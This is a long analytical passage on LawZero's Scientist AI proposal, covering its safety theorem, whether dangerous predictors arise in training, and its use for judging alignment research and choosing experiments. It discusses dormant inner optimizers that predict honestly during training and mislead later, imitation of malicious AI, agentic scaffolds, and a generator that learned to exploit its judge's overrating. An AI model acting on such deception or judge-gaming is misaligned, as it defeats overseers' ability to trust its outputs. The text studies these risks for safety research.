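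Moving the choice from the network into readable code is an improvement, but the choice still isn't neutral, because whoever writes the rule helps decide whether laboratories adopt the method. The Predictor must also answer the "what if" questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Evidence is scarce because once the funder has published 0.80, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had published 0.10. Bengio and colleagues propose setting up toy cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the dataset, but lessons from these cases may not carry over to elections or research funding.

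The critic on LessWrong doubts that a system could learn the right causes without taking actions, since a correlation can have many explanations. A commenter replied that an AI could learn a lot about causes by assuming that they generally precede effects and that people usually describe them correctly. Bengio answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that the training data can include records of what other agents did and what followed. This seems right for ordinary interventions, since history contains many examples, but weaker for the effects of publishing a trusted AI's forecasts, which people have had little chance to observe.

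A different remedy in the 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. This stops a forecast from fulfilling itself, but the funder would get a forecast for a world in which nobody had read it, which could be quite different from the actual world.

### The safety theorem

Training involves chance, including the network's random starting weights, so it might produce a dangerous Predictor even without any reward for consequences. Theorem 5.26, the main safety result of Bengio and colleagues, puts an upper limit on the probability of this.

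They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They then sort all possible Predictors into "loss bands", so that those in the same band have about the same training score and are about equally far from the posterior overall. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under the random starting distribution, before any training.
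- C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In the proof, the total probability of a dangerous Predictor is a sum over the bands. Each band contributes the probability that training is in that band times the fraction of Predictors there that are dangerous. That fraction is at most C_bad times its starting value, which is at most R_shell, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell in any band. Because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1, the total can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

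For example, suppose there are only two bands. In one, 1 in a million random Predictors is dangerous, and in the other, 3 in a million are. Suppose also that training can multiply either fraction by at most 100. Then R_shell is 3 in a million, C_bad is 100, and the limit is 3 in 10,000. If training could multiply the fractions by a million, the limit would be 3, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

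The theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite, so any reassurance must come from separate arguments that both quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the theorem as algebraic once C_bad is assumed to be finite, and they say neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

Bengio's intuitive reason for optimism in the 80,000 Hours interview was that not much evil can come from a randomly initialised neural network. This is surely true of a typical random network, which outputs noise. But a successfully trained Predictor ends up in a band with very low loss, and R_shell has to be small there too. In that band, R_shell describes random networks that by extraordinary luck already predict about as well as a finished system. Nobody has seen such a network, and one that predicted so well might also have much of the ability a harmful plan requires.

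Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need this stronger claim. They argue that the Predictors in a band can err almost anywhere, and that only a tiny share of the possible patterns of error would support any particular harmful plan. They limit the argument to harms that take many coordinated mistakes or very large ones, so it doesn't cover a disaster that could follow from one ordinary mistake.

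### Ten thousand errors or one shared flaw

Their illustration is a Predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 users who were healthy at first. Suppose that this would take 100 risky messages to each user, all of which the guardrail would have to approve by mistake. That makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

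0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the result can be completely different. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 Predictors in the band has a single flaw that makes it mistake slow manipulation for emotional support. Those Predictors approve all 10,000 messages, so the dangerous fraction becomes

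0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × (a negligible number) ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. Any given error could still occur in 1% of Predictors, with 0.1% due to the flaw and 0.9% due to unrelated slips. A tester who measured the errors one at a time would see no difference between the two cases.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also invented, but shared flaws are common in neural networks because a network uses the same weights for every query and so tends to treat similar conversations alike. The flaw can arise without a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues count a systematic misunderstanding as dangerous if it lets the harm through, whatever caused it.

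An appendix gives a geometric argument that doesn't multiply separate error rates. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per possible query. If 10,000 dimensions out of a billion matter for the harm, a random direction has on average one part in 100,000 of its squared length in those dimensions, and much larger shares are exponentially rare.

But a trained network's errors don't necessarily point in a random direction. Bengio and colleagues note that the argument can fail if the harmful errors line up with directions in which many Predictors vary with little change in their training score. A shared flaw that affects a narrow class of conversations could be such an error, so the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare remains a conjecture that someone has to check for each kind of harm.

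### Whether training could favour dangerous Predictors

In his recorded talk, Bengio argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of all predictors. This argument shows that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely to turn up by luck, but not that training won't lead to one. Accurate predictors also occupy a tiny volume, and training finds them anyway because at each step a signal indicates which changes improve the score.

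Bengio and colleagues take account of this in their safety case. They compare a dangerous Predictor to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only if something indicates when it is getting closer. Consequence-invariance removes the direct signal, but an accidental one could remain if training rewards some property that happens to correlate with being dangerous.

The most obvious way the Predictor could acquire a goal is by developing a general ability to plan. Hard questions require a search through possible explanations, and a network trained to answer them might develop a subsystem that searches for ways to reach a goal. Researchers call this an inner optimizer. Its goal might match accurate prediction on the training questions but differ from it elsewhere. In the worst case, it would predict honestly throughout training and mislead people only once they relied on it.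 LawZero's tampering experiment suggests that some models might be able to detect when they are in training.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists what a language model trained only on prediction might be internally, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Hubinger and colleagues argue that developers who know only that they trained a model to predict can't safely do anything with it, because it might behave in any way at all on unfamiliar inputs.

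They are nonetheless fairly hopeful about prediction. They consider predictive models the easiest case they know of for getting a system's internal aims to match its training objective, because that objective is simple. This supports LawZero's choice of objective, although their discussion was about ordinary language models and came before Scientist AI.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of a dangerous pattern doesn't matter. An inner optimizer could do harm only if the Predictor gave wrong answers to many safety questions, and the training score penalises wrong answers. They require training to give safety questions non-negligible weight. They also expect that an inner optimizer would either show up in the Explainer's statements or cause inconsistencies between them.

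In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also argue that a network has limited computation, so working out a plan to take over would make its predictions worse somewhere else. They add that an explanation of the data with a hidden agenda built in would be longer, so the prior would give it a lower probability. They also say that this threat needs more research.

These replies are strong against an optimizer that schemes all the time or errs on common questions, but weaker against one that stays dormant. If it gives wrong answers only in rare circumstances, those answers barely change its average score, and it needn't spend much computation on plotting until those circumstances arise. The penalty for length applies most clearly to the explanations the Predictor weighs, but the worry here is about the network that weighs them.

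Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing Predictors with similar training scores to see whether any property that training responds to distinguishes the more dangerous ones. If one does, C_bad may be large. Red teams could also search for dangerous Predictors within a narrow range of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

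Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result that doesn't need the assumption about C_bad. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, its guarded use becomes as safe as guarded use of the posterior. They have to assume that guarded use of the posterior is safe enough. The result also describes the limit of unlimited computation, so it doesn't guarantee safety at the point where a laboratory with a finite budget has to stop.

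### Simulated agents

A Predictor could also give harmful answers because it models agents well. Much of the data describes people and AI systems that deceive, so predicting that data accurately requires working out what a deceiver would do.

Hubinger and colleagues regard the imitation of a malicious AI as one of the main dangers of predictive models. Someone might ask a language model to continue an alignment paper dated 2035. If the model infers that an AI probably wrote the paper, and that the AI may have been malicious, the most accurate continuation could include errors that such an AI would plant. The user might never know whom the model was imitating. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence. It would be unwise to trust that person, even though they aren't a malign superintelligence themselves. They propose wording the request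 so that the model predicts trustworthy humans.

LawZero proposes instead that the user ask for the probability that the paper's central claim is true, with the Predictor treating the text as evidence. Bengio and colleagues argue that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If the evidence did point to a malicious agent, an honest Predictor would assign a high probability to the harms that agent might cause, and the guardrail would become stricter.

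This would be an advantage over a language model. Hubinger and colleagues explain that one can tell a language model only what somebody might observe, such as that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, and never that the diamond is actually there. LawZero's factual statements are supposed to express the fact itself. This works only if the statements keep their intended meaning, which Bengio has said he can't completely guarantee.

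Users could also reintroduce simulated agents. The LessWrong critic objects that training on human data produces an AI that can play a malicious character. Contextualization is a fair answer as long as users ask factual questions. But anyone with unrestricted access could use the Predictor's probabilities to rebuild ordinary word prediction, and would then have a language model that can play characters, including malicious ones.

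Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public access for this sort of reason. Users could ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. That rule would be a particular problem for alignment researchers, who study how agents behave. They would probably need an exemption, and would then be using a less protected form of the system.

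### Dangers outside the theorem

The LessWrong critic also suggests that Scientist AI, if asked how to cure cancer, might output a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The Predictor only rates statements, but the Explainer or a user could propose such a plan, and the Predictor might correctly give it a high probability of success. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns Predictors that depart from the posterior, and this answer would be honest and accurate. Only the guardrail or the user's judgement could stop the plan.

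Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse in general from their argument. The 2025 proposal lists possible misuses such as help with biological weapons and propaganda tailored to influence elections. An accurate Predictor would be more useful for these purposes than an inaccurate one.

The theorem also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so a Predictor that overlooks a new hazard can count as safe if the data contain no hint of it. This matters in alignment research, where people would want warnings about systems unlike any in the data.

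The guarantee covers a single Predictor. A research group would more likely run many copies and give some copies' answers to others as context. The copies would share the same weights and therefore the same flaws, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. Bengio and colleagues leave the question of whether safety carries over to interacting Predictors to future work.

The argument does not cover agentic scaffolds, and this is its most important exclusion for a laboratory that wants to replace its research agents. The 2025 proposal describes how easily someone could build such a scaffold, even by accident. A program repeatedly queries the Predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, takes that action, and includes the new observations in the next query. The whole system would then pursue a goal, even though the Predictor might still have none.

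LawZero itself plans to build agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI, and that similar mathematics can show it to be safe. The 2026 safety case does not cover such a system. Bengio also said his guarantees so far require training from scratch, so they wouldn't apply to the fine-tuned versions that researchers are likely to get first.

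## Judging hypotheses in alignment research

LawZero's safety case covers a Predictor that answers questions while people or other software do everything else. In alignment research, such a system could judge hypotheses without running experiments. Researchers have more ideas than they can test and read more claims than they can check, so reliable estimates of which ones are right would save them a lot of work.

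### Questions a researcher could ask

Suppose a team has published a method for making AI models admit their coding mistakes. A researcher who wants to build on it could first ask whether the result will replicate:

- Context: "In a preprint dated 4 May 2026, the team wrote that its method cut the share of coding errors that a 7-billion-parameter model concealed from 30% to 12%, averaged over three training runs."
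- Statement: "If a second team repeats the experiment with the published code and ten new training runs, the average share of concealed errors will be below 20%."

The context records what the team wrote, so the Predictor doesn't have to treat it as true. The statement includes a threshold so that anyone who runs the second experiment can tell whether it was true, which a vague statement like "the method works" would not allow.

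With the same context, the researcher could ask whether the method will work on a larger model:

- Statement: "If the team applies the method to a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, the share of concealed errors will fall by at least half."

A third query could test a step in a safety argument. Say a company argues that its coding model is safe because it behaved well in tests:

- Context: "Testers gave the model 10,000 coding tasks that offered it a chance to sabotage the code. Their checks found no sabotage."
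- Statement: "When the company's engineers use the model, it sabotages fewer than one in 1,000 comparable tasks."

The researcher could also compare explanations for the good behaviour. One might be that the model recognised the tests, and another that the tests made sabotage too difficult. Their probabilities needn't add up to 100%, because both could be true, or neither.

### The arithmetic of triage

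The simplest use of these answers is to decide which ideas to test first. If 10 of 100 ideas are good, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both good and bad ideas, it will approve 8 of the 10 good ideas and 18 of the 90 bad ones. About 31% of the 26 approved ideas are then good, compared with 10% of the original 100.

A laboratory that tests only the approved ideas runs 26 experiments instead of 100 and still finds 8 of the 10 good ideas. That is about 3 experiments per good idea, compared with 10 if it tested everything.

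The share of approved ideas that are good falls quickly as good ideas get rarer. For the same judge and 1,000 ideas:

| Good ideas in 1,000 | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved | Share of approved ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 199.8 | 0.4% |

Approval by this judge always multiplies the odds that an idea is good by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If 10 of 100 ideas are good, approval raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9. A judge that was right 95% of the time would multiply the odds by 19. In that case, 68% of approved ideas would be good if 10% of all ideas were good, but only 16% would be if 1% of all ideas were good.

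A mostly wrong list of approved ideas is fine if the laboratory then tests them, since each mistake wastes only one experiment, but not if approval is the last check. If the 100 ideas were untestable safety arguments and a company relied on every one the judge approved, more than two thirds of the arguments it relied on would be wrong.

A probability is more useful than a yes or no because a laboratory can choose its own threshold. If an experiment costs $1,000 and a good idea is worth $5,000, the laboratory should test any idea with more than a 20% chance of being good. But this only works if about 20% of the ideas given a 20% chance turn out to be good.

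### How well AI predicts research results

Nobody has published a test of Scientist AI on questions like these, so the evidence comes from ordinary language models, some with extra training.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. One pair consisted of two methods for jailbreaking a model, or getting it to break its safety rules. The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

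The system chose correctly 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did about as well as guessing, even with the same tool. The scoring was strict, though, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong.

They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) and compared them with the system on 45 pairs from their field, across five topics including alignment. The majority view of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). On 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The evidence for the 77% figure is strong for ideas in published papers, but the evidence that the system beats experts or can judge new ideas is much weaker.

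Choosing the better of two ideas is also easier than the task in the triage example, because both ideas in a pair might be bad. A judge with 77% accuracy on pairs could be much less accurate at predicting whether a single idea will work.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) later reached almost the same accuracy with a much smaller model. The study collected 11,488 pairs of ideas and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, which chose correctly 77.1% of the time.

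In neuroscience, the best-known test is BrainBench, introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Each question shows two versions of a paper's abstract, the original and one with altered results. The researchers counted a language model as choosing the version whose text it predicted better. The models beat human experts, and were right more often when they were more confident.

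But Wen and colleagues consider this task easy, because even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well. This suggests that a model can succeed by picking up patterns in text, without reasoning about an experiment as a scientist would. The task also requires two finished abstracts to compare, which someone with an untested idea doesn't have yet.

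Two studies from October 2026 are closer to daily laboratory work. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict how much a change to another model's training or operation would improve that model. It compares the predictions with the results of real experiments, using 2,653 records from nine research set-ups. Its main measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes is perfect and around 0 if it is random.

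Given only a description of the set-up and the proposed change, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved an average correlation of 0.51 across five set-ups. When it also had records of earlier experiments in the same set-up, the average was 0.77. The records helped far more than extra reasoning. In one set-up, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. The weakest of 13 models with records did better than the strongest without them.

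The other study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same series. It compared their error with the error from always predicting the previous score, and with the unavoidable error that arises because repeated experiments give slightly different results. The best models' error was about halfway between the two.

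Jaffe and Sherburn also had models and human experts direct experiments, and found the models worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest humans began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored single-run improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This weakness is worrying in a judge of alignment papers, which often report small differences from a few runs.

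### Confidence and overrated ideas

For triage, a judge's confidence matters as much as its accuracy, and here the evidence conflicts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models got 14 to 26% right and human experts about 20%. Many questions asked for a number or a written answer, so these scores are not comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

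The experts had a good sense of which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of their stated confidence. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

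BrainBench found that confidence was informative, but it calculated confidence from how much more surprising one abstract was to the model than the other, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model's internal probabilities may therefore contain useful information that its stated confidence doesn't. LawZero wants to train the Predictor so that its stated probabilities are reliable. If that works, the Predictor would have a major advantage over a chatbot as a judge.

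Forecasts can also rank results well and still be biased. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, used GPT-4 to predict 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people, but it consistently overestimated the size of the effects. A model judging alignment methods with that bias could rank them correctly and still make a weak one look good enough to rely on.

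A judge may also get worse once people use it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to propose improvements to others, rewarding it for the gains predicted by a second model, the judge. Early in training, the judge picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, it did so only 37% of the time, worse than chance, because the first model had learned to make proposals that the judge overrated.

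In one case, the judge predicted that a change to a model's optimizer (the procedure that adjusts its weights) would help, but it did harm. The share of proposals for that model family that included the change rose from 30% to 79%. In another version of the experiment, the researchers regularly tested some of the proposals the judge favoured and gave it the results, and its accuracy stayed at 61% or above.

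The same thing could happen to Scientist AI if a laboratory trained an idea generator on the Predictor's scores, or even if researchers kept rewording their proposals by hand until the scores went up. The triage arithmetic depends on the judge staying right 80% of the time, so a laboratory would have to keep testing some of the approved ideas to check its accuracy.

### Empirical and conceptual research

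Most of this evidence concerns measurable results, but not all alignment research produces them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. For the first, they only need to check that a number has improved. The second, ordinary science, is less clear-cut, but people can test ideas with experiments and mathematics. In the third, which he calls conceptual research and which includes philosophy and futurism, they have neither and can only think and argue.

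Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can evaluate it, not how much original thought it took. He excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual advance, because people could test it with mathematics and observations.

He finds both empirical and conceptual work in alignment. In empirical work, researchers have shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned in other ways, and that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning can hide its cheating without stopping it. Conceptual work includes defining agency, identifying threats and constructing safety cases. The boundary between the two can shift, because researchers can now run experiments on some questions about deceptive AI that used to be purely theoretical.

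Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, and a judge that gives probabilities would probably also do better at it. But the two October 2026 studies measured prediction error, accuracy, speed and the like, which belong in his easiest category, and even empirical alignment research is harder than that.

### Why alignment is harder to judge

Past results made the biggest difference in Wang and colleagues' study, but alignment is a young field with few settled results. Carlsmith worries that it has too few good examples and too few experts to give feedback.

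Older fields have more past results to learn from. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained simple trading programs on the outcomes of 402 attempts to replicate studies in the social and behavioural sciences. The programs then traded alongside people in prediction markets, betting on whether 30 other findings would replicate. With a few exceptions, the mixed markets forecast at least as well as markets with only programs.

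Some checks, such as reanalysing a study's data, don't require a record of past replications. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reanalyse published studies, and it reached the original qualitative conclusion in 80% of the cases it could analyse. But reanalysis shows only whether the existing data support a claim, not whether a new experiment would.

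Alignment researchers could build their own record, which might not need to be very large. In one of Wang and colleagues' set-ups, which used reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding, just 34 earlier experiments raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments run at computer speed and often need less computing power than research on making AI more capable. Laboratories would have to record their failures as well as their successes, and under a ban on agents people would have to do more of the work.

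Hypotheses that use contested concepts are harder to judge, because more data may not help. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false. "This model is deceptive" may not qualify, since researchers disagree about what deception in a machine means. They can replace it with a measurable statement, such as the one about concealed coding errors, but that may not capture what they care about.

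Suppose two tests for deception give opposite results. A researcher might conclude that the model is deceptive only in some situations, when one test actually measured poor memory. The Predictor could forecast both results perfectly without anyone noticing the mistake. Expert opinion is also a weak guide, because experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

Many alignment claims are about systems that nobody has built yet. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 records only from other set-ups, each with a different model, its average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Records of the same set-up raised it more. All five models in that test had only 100 to 190 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence that an AI could predict the behaviour of a model thousands of times larger.

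Experience with other systems can mislead. A simple statistical method in the same study predicted that a version of the Muon optimizer would improve one model, because similar changes had mostly helped other models. The change made that model worse, since its standard recipe already used Muon. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records, so general knowledge can sometimes correct for misleading experience. In alignment, though, the new factor might be an ability that no earlier model had.

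The most serious problem is that nobody ever finds out the answers to some questions. If the Predictor gives a 70% probability to each of 1,000 claims about what models intend, nobody can count how many are true. People could only test it on questions with known answers and hope it is equally reliable on the rest. Carlsmith suggests studying how well an AI's good performance carries over from easier to harder questions, but warns that this method fails if the AI is deliberately misleading its testers.

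LawZero's argument that the Predictor would have no goals matters here because a judge without goals has no motive to be honest only when people can check. Its record on checkable questions would therefore be better evidence of its reliability on other questions than a research agent's record would be. But it could still make innocent mistakes, such as the drift in meaning that Bengio can't completely rule out, and nobody would notice them on questions without known answers.

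One of Carlsmith's suggestions could partly test for this. Researchers would put a subtle mistake into a philosophical argument, then see whether people who had missed it could find it with an AI's help. The same test would work on the Predictor, which should give the altered step a lower probability than the original. But the test would cover only mistakes that somebody knew how to make, and alignment researchers also worry about mistakes nobody has thought of.

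### What reasons would add to a number

A numerical score may be enough for triage. Wen and colleagues describe their system as a black box that helps people do little more than prioritise ideas. If such a system gives an idea a low score, the researcher doesn't know whether to abandon the idea, fix it or ignore the score.

Scientist AI could return the Explainer's statements along with its answer, as what Bengio and colleagues call an explanation trace. Take the company that wants to show its coding model is safe, and suppose that its argument has four steps. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps hold:

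1. The test logs are complete: 0.98.
2. The testers' checks would have found any sabotage in the logs: 0.95.
3. The model behaves the same way in ordinary use: 0.60.
4. Any remaining sabotage would be too rare to cause serious damage: 0.97.

The probability that all four hold is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 0.54. From the total alone, the company could tell only that the argument is weak, but the individual probabilities show that nearly all the doubt is about the third step. If new evidence raised that step to 0.90, the total would rise to 0.81, while perfect logs would raise it only to 0.55.

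It is less clear whether giving reasons makes the final number more accurate. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing between two ideas. Its accuracy was about 48%, compared with 77% when they trained it only on the correct choices. They suspect the reasoning they trained it on, which GPT-4.1 had written itself, was poor. Sehwag and colleagues found that background knowledge chosen by experts improved models' predictions by about 3 percentage points, while background that the models wrote themselves often made the predictions worse.

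Scientist AI's training is meant to penalise reasons that don't fit the final answer, which should discourage empty justifications. But the reasons and the answer could fit together and still be wrong. A clear list of reasons could then make people trust a wrong answer more than they would if they saw the answer alone.

In conceptual research, the reasons for a judgment matter more than the probability attached to it. If the Predictor assigned a proposed definition of agency a 35% chance of being right, a researcher could do very little with that number, because it wouldn't lead to an experiment. An argument for or against the definition would be more useful, because other people could examine it.

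LawZero's safety case is itself partly conceptual, and researchers might want to use the Predictor to estimate the probability that it holds. That estimate would be weak evidence, because a Predictor with a hidden flaw might give the same high probability as a sound one. But if the Explainer reported a gap in the argument, people could check for themselves whether the gap was real.

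## Choosing experiments and producing ideas without an agent

Judging a hypothesis helps only if somebody has thought of it and found a way to test it. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that Scientist AI could help with both. In the research cycle they describe, scientists collect data, form competing theories to explain it, design and run an experiment to tell the theories apart, and add the results to the data. Scientist AI would suggest theories and experiments, and people would run the experiments.

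An agent trained by reinforcement learning would learn by trial and error which experiments are useful. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that only makes predictions can instead calculate how much information an experiment is likely to provide before anyone runs it.

### Expected information gain

Suppose a laboratory wants to follow up LawZero's tampering experiment, in which language models located the sentence where researchers had disturbed their activations. One hypothesis is that the models detect the tampering itself. The alternative is that tampering makes a sentence harder to read, and the models simply point to whichever sentence gave them trouble. The Predictor gives the first hypothesis a probability of 50%, and the laboratory is considering two tests (all the numbers are invented):

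- Test A shows a model one tampered sentence and one that is garbled but untampered. The result is positive if the model picks the tampered one. This has a 90% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false.
- Test B repeats the original experiment on another model. The result is positive if that model also succeeds, which has a 60% chance if the hypothesis is true and 40% if it is false.

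The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a yes-or-no question, which measures our uncertainty about the answer, is 1 bit when the probability of "yes" is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. An experiment's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the result.

Test A comes out positive with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The hypothesis then has a probability of 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. A negative result has probability 0.45. It lowers the hypothesis's probability to 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11, which leaves 0.50 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.60 bits, down from 1 bit before the test, so Test A gains about 0.40 bits.

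Test B moves the hypothesis to either 0.60 or 0.40. Both leave 0.97 bits, so it gains only 0.03.

An experiment is informative only if the competing explanations predict different results. For Test B they make nearly the same prediction, so the laboratory would learn little from it, even though its result is harder to predict because positive and negative are equally likely. The laboratory might still run Test B first if it cost a fiftieth as much.

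The calculation needs only the probability of the hypothesis and the probability of each result if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The Predictor would estimate these probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary code would use them to rank the experiments. Statisticians have studied this approach, called Bayesian experimental design, for decades. The mathematics is well established, but the ranking is only as good as the Predictor's estimates.

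The measure also has two limitations. It counts a bit of information about a trivial question the same as a bit about an important one, so a person still has to choose the question. It also covers only the explanations on the list. If a third explanation, which the Explainer never proposed, is true, Test A could come out positive and make everyone more confident in the wrong answer.

In this simple form it also accounts for only one step ahead. Building a better tool for reading activations would score zero, even if the tool made the next twenty experiments possible, because building it doesn't answer a question by itself. Much alignment research is work of this kind. Code could score whole sequences of experiments instead, but a program that plans long sequences of actions towards a result is closer to an agent.

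### Sampling theories and experiments

A program choosing between two tests can score both. But an experiment with five features and ten options for each has 100,000 possible designs, and most real experiments have more. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training an experiment generator with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), the sampling methods they also suggested for training the Predictor.

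A GFlowNet builds a design one choice at a time and learns to produce each design with probability proportional to its score. Suppose only three designs exist, whose scores are their information gains of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.03. The first two change the text, and the third changes the model. The scores add up to 0.63, so the network should first choose to change the text with probability 0.60 / 0.63, or 95%. If it does, it should then pick the 0.40 design two times out of three. The three designs then come up 63%, 32% and 5% of the time.

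A program that maximised the score would return the first design every time. Variety is useful because the scores are estimates, and the second design may be better. The system would sample theories the same way. An explanation with a 5% probability would turn up in about one draw in twenty, so researchers would see some unlikely ideas as well as the obvious ones.

Calculating the exact information gain of every candidate would be slow, because it means averaging over all the theories and all the possible results. Bengio and colleagues suggest training another network to estimate it from invented experiments:

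1. The current generator proposes an experiment.
2. The system draws a relevant theory according to its posterior probability.
3. It draws a result according to what that theory predicts.
4. Code divides the probability of the result under that theory by its overall probability and takes the logarithm.

For Test A, the fourth step gives these values:

| Theory drawn | Result drawn | How often | Value in bits |
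|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | Positive | 45% | 0.71 |
| Hypothesis true | Negative | 5% | −2.17 |
| Hypothesis false | Positive | 10% | −1.46 |
| Hypothesis false | Negative | 40% | 0.83 |

The weighted average is 0.40, the same as before. After many such draws, the estimator network learns to predict that average directly from an experiment's description, and its output becomes the score for training the generator.

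This process involves no real experiments, so Bengio and colleagues can claim that it doesn't need reinforcement-learning agents. The generator does receive a reward, and they use that word, but the reward comes from the system's own predictions rather than from laboratory results.

But the generator still learns to seek high scores, so it could learn to propose experiments whose value the Predictor overestimates, much as the idea generator trained by Lin and colleagues learned to exploit its judge. LawZero's safety theorem covers the Predictor but not a generator trained this way. Bengio and colleagues would use the guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments.

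GFlowNets have had some success in chemistry. In the 2021 paper that introduced them, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues used one to assemble small molecules from fragments, scoring each molecule by a trained model's estimate of how strongly it would bind to a protein. The GFlowNet found a more varied set of high-scoring molecules than the methods they compared it with. Designing molecules is a much better-defined problem than designing alignment experiments, because the fragments come from a fixed list and a computer can score the result in moments. Since the scores were only estimates, the experiment showed that the method searches well but didn't test whether the molecules would work as drugs.

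### One experiment from idea to write-up

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, uses a scheme by the research group Epoch AI that splits AI research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Applied to the follow-up on tampering, the scheme shows how the work would be divided:

| Phase | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose the question and set a budget | Person |
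| Design | Propose explanations | Explainer |
| Design | Estimate how likely each explanation and result is | Predictor |
| Design | Propose tests and rank them | Experiment generator and fixed code |
| Design | Screen the best test for danger, then approve it | Guardrail, then a person |
| Build | Write the garbled sentences and the code that disturbs activations | Person |
| Run | Launch the test on each model | Fixed code |
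| Run | Notice and repair failed runs | Person |
| Analyse | Update the probability of each explanation | Predictor |
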